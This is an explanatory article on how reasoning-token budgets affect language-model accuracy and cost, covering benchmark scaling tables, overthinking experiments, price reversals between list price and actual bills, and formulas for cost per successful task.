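On problems that take several steps, a model's accuracy tends to rise by a similar number of percentage points each time its reasoning tokens double. After enough doublings the gains shrink and eventually stop, but the cost of those tokens keeps doubling. If each doubling adds five points and tokens cost $40 per million, going from 1,000 reasoning tokens to 2,000 adds 4 cents per question, and going from 16,000 to 32,000 adds 64 cents for the same gain.

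### From o1's curve to the 2026 benchmarks

A chart in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which OpenAI published when it announced o1, shows the model's accuracy on the AIME rising smoothly with computing, plotted on a logarithmic scale. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, described the relationship as log-linear, meaning that accuracy rises by the same amount each time computing is multiplied by the same factor. On ARC Prize's test, o1 took 70 hours to complete 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

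OpenAI also reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, 83% with a vote across 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. These gains came from more attempts, so they are only indirect evidence about longer traces, but extra attempts also use more tokens. Voting used 64 times the tokens to gain nine points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, because it doesn't help on questions the model usually gets wrong.

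At about the same time, Snell and colleagues (2024) made the broader claim that letting a model reason longer can improve it more than giving it more weights (cited in Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*). The title of the 2024 paper limits the claim to computing that developers allocate "optimally", and much of the later research has been about what that means.

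The 2026 benchmarks measure the pattern on newer models. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Petri nets, diagrams in which counters move between places according to fixed rules. Engineers use them to model factories and software. A question might ask for the fewest moves that put three counters in a certain place, or whether the system can ever get stuck. The prompt contains all the information the model needs. The benchmark has 1,600 questions at each of three difficulty levels, and guessing would get about 25% right.

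| Model | Questions | Medium effort | High effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Easy | 82.7% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard | 31.3% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Easy | 84.3% | 90.4% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hard | 58.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | Easy | 93.9% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | Hard | 52.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Easy | 38.8% | 53.9% | 68.9% |
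| GPT-5.6 Luna | Hard | 24.6% | 28.0% | 34.4% |

Extra effort helped most on questions that were hard for the model but within its reach. Between medium and xhigh effort, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 46.5 points on the hard questions and 13.7 on the easy ones, where it had less room to improve. Luna, a much cheaper model, did no better than guessing on the hard questions at medium effort and gained less than 10 points from two steps up. Claude Opus 5 stopped improving on hard questions after high effort. Models use different numbers of tokens at the same effort level, so the steps are not the same size for every model.

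In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran 11 models at several effort levels on 820 problems that Meta commissioned from experts. The problems need only everyday knowledge but combine several kinds of reasoning. One asks which building hosted a meeting described in a 1955 letter, but the letterhead has a ZIP code, and ZIP codes did not exist until 1963. They score each model on a statistical scale that accounts for question difficulty, and the published results span about three units. Six of the models gained between 0.6 and 0.9 units from low to high effort, about the gap between two distinct frontier models. The strongest model, GPT-5.4 Pro, gained 0.012 from high to xhigh, well within the margin of error.

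Turning reasoning on raised scores more than most later increases in effort. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored −0.85 with reasoning off and +0.17 at medium effort.

More reasoning also stops helping at some point on tasks that involve tools. In *FutureSim* (2026), where models forecast world events, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose with each increase in reasoning effort up to high, but did not improve further at xhigh. The model also made many more tool calls at high effort, so some of the improvement may have come from gathering more information rather than reasoning longer.

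### The Token Economy Score

To compare gains across tasks, someone has to decide how many tokens an extra point of accuracy is worth. Wani and colleagues proposed a formula in *The Reasoning Tax*:

Token Economy Score = accuracy points gained ÷ token multiplier

Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on maths problems from 53.0% to 77.1% but used 4.5 times as many tokens. Dividing the 24.1-point gain by 4.5 gives a score of about 5.4. Wani and colleagues call reasoning efficient if it scores above 1, marginal between 0 and 1, and wasteful or harmful at zero or below.

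Their 151 runs covered 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks. They formed 77 comparisons between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one, mostly from the same family. Gemini has no non-reasoning version, so they compared it with the best non-reasoning model from any company, which mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences between the models. They left out one pair in which the non-reasoning version of Grok wrote 870,000 tokens and the reasoning version 48,000, probably because of a malfunction.

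| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Average return on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 30 | The highest |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing programs | Varies | Above 1 |
| IFBench | Following detailed instructions | 58 | Above 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 2,500 | Slightly positive |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 198 | Low |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 12,000 | Low |
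| CritPt | Research-level physics | 71 | Hard to interpret, because models without reasoning get almost nothing right |

Wani and colleagues conclude that a task's structure is a better predictor than its difficulty of how much extra reasoning helps. Each step in a maths proof or a program depends on earlier ones, so working through them in order helps. Many MMLU-Pro questions depend on recalling a fact, so extra reasoning helps less.

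#### What a step up in effort added

They also scored individual increases in effort. The last column below is calculated from their figures by dividing the change in accuracy by their score for that increase.

| Model and benchmark | Step | Change in accuracy | Score before | Score after | Tokens multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | medium to xhigh | +2.3 | 8.05 | 3.76 | 2.3 |
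| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | medium to xhigh | −0.5 | 3.27 | 0.98 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | medium to xhigh | +1.5 | 1.33 | 0.30 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | high to xhigh | +0.3 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | high to xhigh | +1.3 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | high to max | −1.7 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | high to max | +2.4 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 1.6 |

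The score fell at every step, even where accuracy rose. On MMLU-Pro, the figures imply that GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort used about 20 times as many tokens as the version without reasoning and gained about six percentage points in accuracy. Medium effort gained between four and five points using roughly three and a half times as many tokens as the version without reasoning.

Several of the changes are too small to mean much. GPT-5.2's 2.3-point gain on the AIME amounts to less than one question. A model that gets about 90% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right will vary by around two points through chance alone, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.7-point loss there is weak evidence that max effort did harm. The changes on MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam are more reliable because those benchmarks have more questions. A 1.5-point gain on MMLU-Pro amounts to 180 questions.

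Wani and colleagues recommend starting at medium or high effort, testing the next level on a sample of your own questions, and moving up only if the gain justifies the extra tokens and time. This advice does not depend on their formula, which has several weaknesses.

#### Problems with the score

The formula divides by the whole multiplier, including the tokens the model would have written anyway. This has odd results in some cases, as three invented examples show:

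| Example | Points gained | Tokens without reasoning | Tokens with reasoning | Token Economy Score | Points per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly free gain | 0.5 | 2,000 | 2,020 | 0.5 | 25 |
| A task with short answers | 10 | 100 | 2,100 | 0.48 | 5 |
| A task with long answers | 10 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 5 | 5 |

In the first example, reasoning gains half a point and adds only 20 tokens, but it scores as marginal. A half-point gain can never score above 0.5 unless reasoning reduces the number of tokens. The other two examples have the same gain and the same 2,000 extra tokens, so a customer would pay the same extra amount for each. One scores ten times as high as the other because its answers were longer to begin with.

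This may exaggerate the difference between task types, because a multiple-choice answer on MMLU-Pro is far shorter than a program on LiveCodeBench. Knowledge questions probably gain less from reasoning, as evidence from other benchmarks also suggests, but the size of the gap in these scores is uncertain.

The score is also misleading when accuracy falls. Losing one point at twice the tokens scores −0.5, while losing one point at ten times the tokens scores −0.1, which looks better but is worse.

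Wani and colleagues acknowledge that the break-even point is a convention. They chose one point of accuracy per multiple of tokens as a default and suggest that users adjust it. The value of a correct answer varies enormously between uses, and so does the price of a token. The formula also gives every point equal weight, though going from 95% to 100% eliminates every error and going from 50% to 55% eliminates a tenth of them.

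Their chart of cost against efficiency has a similar flaw. It separates cheap from expensive runs at a median of $19.69 per benchmark, but the benchmarks differ in size by a factor of 400. One MMLU-Pro run by Qwen3-235B cost $92.07 on a cloud service, or 0.8 cents per question, while a GPQA Diamond run by the larger Qwen3.5-397B cost $4.89, or 2.5 cents per question. Anyone choosing a model for a stream of requests needs the cost per question.

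### Overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning beyond the point where it helps. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, where the model has the right answer but generates unnecessary tokens before giving it, from harmful overthinking, where it has the right answer and then abandons it. The rechecks described earlier are mostly verbose overthinking.

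People cite both correlations and experiments as evidence that longer reasoning makes answers worse. Long traces tend to end in wrong answers, but hard questions lead to both long traces and mistakes, so this correlation doesn't show that length causes errors. Testing whether it does requires an experiment that varies the length of reasoning on the same question.

#### Long traces and hard questions

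In the logic puzzles of *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), token count and accuracy had a raw correlation of −0.58, mainly because harder puzzles led to longer traces.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes much of this effect. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, made this comparison using answers from six open reasoning models and many people to three sets of problems. The main set, H-ARC, consists of visual puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from examples. Wrong traces there were about 2.2 times as long as right ones overall. Among answers to the same puzzle, they were about 1.3 times as long after adjusting for differences in how much each model writes.

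Difficulty therefore explains most, but not all, of the difference on H-ARC. On a set of questions about everyday physical and social situations, wrong traces were about 1.4 times as long as right ones for the same question. On a set of relational reasoning problems, right traces were longer when Wang analysed the models alone, but wrong traces were longer when the analysis included the human data. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on that set, so neither result is strong evidence.

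The link between longer traces and failure that remains after this matching could still reflect difficulty specific to one model. Each model answered each question once, and a puzzle that is easy for most models may be hard for one of them, which then writes a long trace and fails. To settle this, Wang proposes giving the same model random token budgets on the same question and sampling several answers at each budget. Failed traces did differ in content from successful ones of similar length. On H-ARC they contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually", and on the relational problems they contained more repetition.

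People showed the opposite pattern on H-ARC. Their successful attempts at a puzzle took longer than their failed ones, probably in part because some people gave up early. Unless training discourages long reasoning, a reasoning model has no incentive to stop early, so it can keep going on a problem it won't solve.

After controlling for differences between models and between questions, Koussios and colleagues found that longer answers on PetriBench were mostly no more or less likely to be right. The exception was finding the fewest moves to a target, where longer answers were more often right. That task requires a deep search towards one goal, and a model that stops early may not have reached it.

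#### Making a model reason for longer

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt names two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant snippets, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. The snippets are statements about probabilities in one version and Python code in the other.

They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model for a small or large amount of reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model choose the length, collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. The natural version keeps the question the same but does not control why one trace is longer than another, so only the controlled version tests whether asking for more reasoning does harm.

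| Model | Irrelevant text | Method | Effect of longer reasoning on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Probabilities | Controlled | Fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Python code | Controlled | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% |
| OpenAI o3 | Probabilities | Controlled | Roughly stable |
| OpenAI o3 | Python code | Controlled | Rose, from a lower starting point |
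| DeepSeek-R1 | Probabilities, five snippets | Natural | Fell from 70% to 30% |

In the traces, the models first noticed the irrelevant details, then considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. They tried to use everything in the prompt. This is sensible on an exam question, where every number usually matters, but it causes errors when a business pastes in documents unrelated to the request.

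R1's severe decline did not appear in the controlled version, so it may reflect whatever led R1 to write a long trace. The two methods also gave different results on logic-grid puzzles, which involve matching people to houses or pets from a list of clues. Several models did better when asked for more reasoning, but among repeated answers to the same puzzle, the longer ones were usually less accurate. Comparing only long and short traces would have made extra reasoning look harmful on these puzzles.

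Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and they designed their own tasks to provoke it. In another of these tasks, predicting a student's grade, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant details. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this. The results show that added reasoning can cause errors, for example when the prompt contains misleading material. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, and the models tested date from the first half of 2025.

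A later study, *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026), intervened more directly in the trace by setting its exact length for two open models with 32 billion weights. It inserted "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early and cut the model off at the limit. One model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. The general shape is plausible, but the figures are inconsistent, so the small decline at the end deserves little weight. The test had 60 problems with one answer each, and no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives 55.8%. The paper also reports that, beyond 8,000 tokens, 43 wrong answers became right and 61 right answers became wrong. That should have lowered accuracy by 30 points, but the reported accuracy rose by about one.

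Caldarella and colleagues measured how often models lose a right answer along the way. They stopped each trace after every step and made the model answer at once, which showed when it could first have given the right answer. Most of their tests used five open models that answer questions about images. One of them, DualMind-VLM, scored as follows on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, and on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams:

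| Benchmark | No reasoning | Normal reasoning | Stopping at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 40.1% | 49.7% | 60.9% |
| AI2D | 82.9% | 83.3% | 87.2% |

Normal reasoning helped on MathVerse and made little difference on AI2D. On both, the model could have given the right answer earlier on many questions it ended up getting wrong. Across the five models, stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average.

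No real system could do this, because it would have to know the right answer to stop there. The method also counts lucky guesses. A model that picked at random among four options at each of ten stopping points would hit the right one at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues respond that the losses were more common on questions with free-form answers (24%), which are much harder to guess, than on multiple-choice ones (11%). That is a reasonable response to the concern about pure guessing, but a model that considers several candidate answers will still often pass through the right one without good grounds to choose it.

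Stopping the model earlier removed up to half of the wasted steps but did not reduce the number of right answers lost. The best stopping point varies from question to question, so a general rule cuts off some traces before they reach the right answer. Most of the losses came from faulty logic or reinterpreting the image, and few came from arithmetic.

Models sometimes stop reasoning too soon. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), long inputs made two models write shorter traces, check their work less and answer less accurately. When the researchers extended those traces with an instruction to check everything again, both models became more accurate. The extra reasoning helped even with the long input still in place, and helped more without it.

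These experiments support a limited version of the second claim. Added reasoning can turn right answers wrong, especially if the prompt contains misleading material or the model has already settled on an answer. The formula for checking also predicts net harm on tasks a model almost always gets right. But in the effort comparisons above, raising the setting usually helped or made no difference. The declines were small, and most occurred at the top settings.

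#### Running out of room

Long traces can also hit the output limit before the model answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on very simple questions. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model running at max effort, averaged more than 13,000 reasoning tokens per question and hit the limit in 2% of its attempts.

Such failures can distort comparisons between effort settings. In the Meta study, GPT-5.4 returned no usable answer in 2.3% of its attempts at xhigh, which pulled its plain average at that setting below its average at high effort. When Patel and colleagues treated those attempts as missing data, xhigh scored higher. Their approach is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but a customer who pays for 13,000 tokens and receives nothing would count the attempt as a failure.

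### Tasks that gain little

Reasoning works from the model's training and the prompt, so more tokens rarely supply a fact that is in neither. A model that never learned when a particular bridge opened can narrow down the decade from the style of construction, but it cannot work out the year. In the Meta study, going from medium to high effort gained 0.26 units on logical problems and about 0.12 on problems about world knowledge.

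OpenAI's first results for o1 were consistent with this. The model scored higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology, whose questions probably depend more on recall and less on calculation. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the difference was about three points. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain in scores.

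The gain on MMLU was also small because GPT-4o already got 88% right, which left little room to improve. A model that scores 95% without reasoning can gain at most five points, so at ten times the tokens its Token Economy Score cannot exceed 0.5. Models now exceed 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). Scores on GPQA Diamond may have risen in the same way. Reasoning models gained a great deal on it in 2024, but the low returns that Wani and colleagues found in 2026 may come partly from higher starting scores and not only from missing facts.

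More reasoning can still help on a test that looks saturated. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, in groups of four close variants, and asked each model every question several times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also measured the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times in a row, a much stricter standard that requires 16 right answers out of 16.

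By that measure, raising the effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its score from 63.1% to 80.5%. If the test had required only at least one correct answer out of the 16, the score would have been close to 100% at both settings, and the extra reasoning would have looked useless. The stricter measure matters for automated processes that repeat a simple task thousands of times, because a small error rate on each attempt adds up.

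The benefit depended heavily on the type of question:

| Gemini 4 Carbon | Low effort | High effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and rule-following | 55.1% | 97.5% | 42.4 points |
| Visual perception | 66.8% | 69.9% | 3.1 points |

The vision questions ask, for example, how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. About 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models were perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. A model that misreads an image probably bases its later reasoning on the same misreading, just as a model with a false belief about leap years repeats the error each time it rechecks. Caldarella and colleagues found that reinterpreting the image in words was one of the main ways models lost a right answer.

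The benefit of extra effort also varied by model. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol lost 18 to 20 points at low effort by the strict measure, while Gemini 4 Neon scored the same at low effort as at xhigh, within the margin of error. At xhigh, Neon averaged 9,852 reasoning tokens per question, which cost almost 15 cents at its list price of $15 per million tokens, for questions a person can answer in a minute. Astra averaged 204 reasoning tokens at xhigh, which cost 0.8 cents, and scored higher.

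On the smaller models, low effort gave most of the benefit of reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% by the strict measure with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort achieved 78% of that improvement. These results are also a check on the counting experiments from 2025, because the newer models mostly became more reliable on simple questions as they reasoned more. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model still either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a riddle whose details Kelly and colleagues had changed. This resembles how o3 treated trivial questions as famous paradoxes when Gema and colleagues phrased them that way.

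### Where long reasoning decides the result

For some problems, extra tokens turn useless answers into useful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol on the hard Petri-net questions is the clearest measured case. At medium effort it scored 31.3%, a little better than guessing, so its answers would have been no use to anyone who needed to know whether a system could get stuck. At xhigh it was right more than three quarters of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon's improvement on maths and rule-following, from 55.1% to 97.5%, matters in a similar way, because a process that fails almost half the time needs a person to check every result.

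These problems have many steps that depend on one another, and the prompt supplies all the facts. Long reasoning helps even more when something outside the model can check the answer. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, where it scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI did not need a method for choosing among the submissions because the contest's tests identified the successful programs. On GPQA Diamond, which had no such test, 64 attempts added less than a point.

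Mathematical proof combines both advantages. Kelly and colleagues list a 2026 formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, the proof checker described earlier, among the recent achievements of language models. The hypothesis concerns a family of functions used to study how prime numbers are distributed, and it had been open since the nineteenth century. Most number theorists already believed it, so a model that answered "true" would have added nothing. Mathematicians lacked a complete proof, and no short response could contain one. An attempt that goes wrong after a million tokens fails Lean's check, so it wastes money but does not mislead anyone. Kelly and colleagues mention the result as an example of what models can do at their best and do not compare effort settings, so it does not show how much each additional doubling of tokens contributed.

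## From price per token to cost per successful task

A company choosing between models can compare them by list price, cost per request or cost per successful task. The last is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks done to the required standard.

Models can rank differently on price per token, cost per request and cost per successful task. Suppose model A costs $4 per million output tokens, writes 10,000 tokens per request and succeeds 80% of the time, while model B costs $10 per million, writes 3,000 tokens and succeeds 50% of the time. A is cheaper per token, B is cheaper per request (3 cents against 4), and A is cheaper per successful task (5 cents against 6).

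### When the lower list price brings the higher bill

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of tasks, 11,872 questions in all, ranging from competition maths to open-ended chat. They defined each model's list price as the sum of its input and output prices, then compared every pair of models on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. The share ranged from 10.7% on the chat questions to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects.

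Google's Gemini 3 Flash then cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14. But running all nine sets cost $643 with Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2. MMLU-Pro alone cost $219 with Flash and $35 with GPT-5.2.

An AIME problem illustrates the cause. It asks for a probability in a lottery where players pick four numbers out of ten. Both models got the right answer, 116, by much the same method.

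| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Visible answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of the output | $0.014 | $0.037 |

Flash wrote 25 times as many reasoning tokens at less than a quarter of the price per token, and its answer cost about two and a half times as much. Flash would have been cheaper on this problem if its total output had stayed under about 4,800 tokens.

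To find out how much of the mismatch comes from reasoning, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill as if reasoning tokens were free. The average number of reversals among the 28 pairs of models fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per set of tasks. The correlation between the ranking by list price and the ranking by cost, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly, rose from 0.56 to 0.87. They did not rerun the models with reasoning switched off, so the results show where the expense came from but not what the models would have cost without reasoning, since some would have written longer visible answers instead.

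The published bills for each model and set show that in 25 of the 55 reversals, a model with a lower list price cost more than Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without reasoning. These include the most extreme reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku. Another 16 come from two pairs with nearly equal list prices, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro at $14 and GPT-5.2 at $15.75. Among reasoning models whose list prices differed by at least half, the model with the lower list price cost more in 14 of 171 comparisons, or 8%. List price is therefore a poor guide to actual cost when two models have similar prices or when only one of them reasons, but it is a better guide than the headline figure suggests when two reasoning models are far apart in price.

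Which model costs less also depends on the task. On AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cost 53% more than GPT-5.2, but on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.2 cost 67% more than Opus.

In a May 2026 revision, Chen and colleagues extended the test to twelve sets, including agent tasks, and found reversals in 32% of 336 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more to run. Agents add a second source of variation in cost, because one model may take ten times as many turns as another to finish the same task, and the model rereads the history on each turn.

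Two features of the study limit what a buyer can conclude from it. Each model ran at one reasoning setting, with GPT-5.2 at high effort and GPT-5 Mini at medium, so changing the effort could reverse some of the results again. Chen and colleagues also analysed cost separately from quality, so a model that quickly gives a wrong answer looks cheap in these figures.

### The same question at different costs

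The cost varies even when the same model answers the same question. Chen and colleagues sent 60 AIME problems to three models six times each, with identical prompts. On average, the longest of the six traces for a question was 2.6 times the length of the shortest. GPT-5 Mini varied most, and on one question its longest run used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens as its shortest. The largest ratio on any question was 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

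This variation limits the accuracy of any cost forecast. Chen and colleagues tried to predict a question's cost before sending it, and prompt length barely helped. Predicting from the five most similar past questions worked better, but the average error was still 3.1 cents, compared with 4.0 cents for always guessing the model's average cost.

A company with a large volume of requests can mostly ignore this variation because it averages out. When GPT-5 Mini answered the same question repeatedly, its reasoning token count typically varied by 38% around the average. The mean of 100 such runs would vary by about 4%, and the mean of 10 by about 12%. But a developer who tries two models on ten questions each and finds one 10% cheaper has learned very little about which is cheaper.

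### Small models with long traces

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, call the cost of long traces in small models an "Overthinking Tax". Their benchmark has 200 problems in maths, programming and science, and they report each model's accuracy, average output and total output cost. The last column below is the total output cost divided by the number of right answers. The price per million tokens is also calculated from their figures.

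| Model | Output price per million | Average output tokens | Right answers out of 200 | Cost of the run | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, max effort | $0.28 | 83,585 | 165 | $4.70 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | $15.00 | 3,177 | 164 | $9.50 | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max effort | $0.87 | 72,626 | 160 | $12.60 | $0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $0.15 | 116,222 | 43 | $3.50 | $0.08 |
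| Qwen3.5-397B | $2.35 | 26,178 | 135 | $12.30 | $0.09 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.20 | 55,329 | 104 | $35.40 | $0.34 |

Qwen3.5-9B costs about a sixteenth as much per token as the larger Qwen3.5-397B. Its run cost less than a third as much, but each correct answer cost 8 cents, against 9 for the larger model. Long traces and wrong answers used up nearly all of its price advantage. On the maths problems, the small model averaged 200,000 tokens and got 9% right. It also left 157 problems unsolved, which someone would still have to deal with.

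The 27-billion-weight model is the most expensive in the table, partly because it wrote about twice as many tokens as Qwen3.5-397B and partly because the provider charged more for each one.

A model with a low price per token can still be cheaper when it writes long traces. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for almost the same accuracy, but its right answers cost half as much. Its traces would have had to be about 54 times as long to cancel the difference in price per token. Du and colleagues chose problems on which models differed most in token use, so the gaps are probably wider than a business would see in its own work.

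### What a right answer cost in July 2026

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) recorded the cost and correctness of every call. On July 18, 2026, Moon gave three models the 30 problems from that year's AIME, a contest held after the models' documented training cutoffs. Moon fixed the scoring rules and the analysis before looking at the results, and included the cost of wrong answers in the total. The requests did not specify an effort setting, so each model used its default: medium for GPT-5.6 Terra and high for the two Claude models.

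| Model | Right answers | Average cost per call | Cost per right answer | Median cost per call | Most expensive call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 | $0.018 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 | $0.041 | $0.53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 | $0.105 | $1.99 |

Sonnet 5 has 150 calls because it answered each problem five times. For all three models, the average cost is higher than the median because a few calls were very expensive. A single problem accounted for 31% of Fable 5's total cost in the test. A budget based on the median call would underestimate Fable 5's bill by about half.

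Moon also ran Sonnet 5 with the effort explicitly set to high. According to Anthropic's documentation, high was already the default, so the two sets of requests should have behaved alike. The explicit requests cost an average of 1.03 cents, or 15%, more, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. The model got 139 of 150 answers right with the explicit setting and 137 with the default, a difference well within chance. Moon always queued the explicit request first, so conditions on the provider's side may have differed slightly between the two. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the value of extra effort, but it suggests caution about any study that reports a 10% or 15% cost difference between two settings.

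A correct answer can cost far more than a wrong one. With the effort set to high, Sonnet 5 attempted problem 11 five times. The only correct call cost $0.39, about 600 times as much as the cheapest call, which cost $0.00065 and was wrong. With the effort setting left out, all five calls gave the same wrong answer for $0.00065 each. Judged by cost per request, leaving the setting out looks better, even though it never solved the problem.

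### What an error has to cost

Terra costs about a ninth as much as Fable per correct answer. That comparison counts a wrong answer only as a small amount of wasted money, which is accurate for a maths contest. In a business, a wrong answer can lead to a refund, a complaint or a faulty product, so the business needs to know how much it costs to avoid one more error.

Over the 30 problems, Fable cost $6.47 and Terra $0.70. The extra $5.78 bought two more right answers, at $2.89 each. The same calculation works for any two models:

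cost of avoiding one error = (cost per request of the more expensive model − cost per request of the cheaper model) ÷ (difference in success rate)

The break-even cost of an error is ($0.2158 − $0.0232) ÷ (1.000 − 0.933) = $2.89. Fable is worth buying if an error costs the customer more than that, and otherwise Terra is. If an error costs 50 cents, a thousand questions cost about $57 with Terra ($23 for the model and $33 for the errors) and $216 with Fable. If an error costs $20, they cost about $1,360 with Terra and still $216 with Fable.

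The method is sound, but $2.89 per avoided error is a rough number because it depends on only two errors, both Terra's. If the models were equally good and two errors had fallen at random among their 60 answers, both would have been Terra's about a quarter of the time. Moon's 95% intervals for accuracy run from 78% to 99% for Terra and from 88% to 100% for Fable. Avoiding an error would cost $9.63 if Fable's real advantage on such problems were two percentage points, and $1.28 if it were 15 points. The average cost is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one expensive problem. Varying Fable's cost across Moon's interval, with everything else unchanged, gives results from about $1.30 to $5.20.

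Both models are also out of date. At Fable 5.2's prices, the figure would fall to $2.24 for the same tokens. A company can get a better estimate by running two or three hundred of its own tasks through each candidate model.

The same formula applies to raising the effort setting. Du and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 got 172 problems right for $28.20 at medium effort and 180 for $79.60 at xhigh, so each extra right answer cost about $6.40.

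Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, turned this reasoning into a general score. They assign a price to an error, meaning the amount that a customer would pay to avoid one, and further prices to each second of waiting and to each case where the system declines to answer. The best model is the one with the lowest sum:

total cost per question = model cost + (waiting time × price of waiting) + (error rate × price of an error) + (refusal rate × price of a refusal)

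One study tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 difficult maths problems. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others, but were still the better choice on average once an error cost more than 20 cents. Counting the cost of waiting raises that threshold. When a minute of waiting cost up to $5, reasoning models were generally the better choice only if an error cost more than $10.

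Putting a price on an error is the hard part. Zellinger and Thomson do this for medical diagnosis. They take an average malpractice payout of about $500,000, and assume that two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error, that a doctor faces one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. An error then costs $500,000 × (2/3 ÷ 100,000) ÷ (1/100), or about $333. At that price, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $3.33 per diagnosis, more than the most expensive call in Moon's test. The figure counts only malpractice payouts and leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so it is a low estimate for anyone who cares about more than the hospital's liability.

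Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful human work should usually buy the most capable model, because errors cost far more than tokens. Their conclusion holds if that model makes noticeably fewer errors on the task than a cheaper one, which is unlikely for a chatbot that gives out a shop's opening hours.

### Adding review and retries

In many businesses a person looks at the result before anyone uses it, and a failed attempt leads to another try. Let c be the model's cost per attempt, v the cost of reviewing one result and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the company keeps trying until it gets an acceptable result, it needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average and reviews every one of them:

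cost per successful task = (c + v) ÷ p

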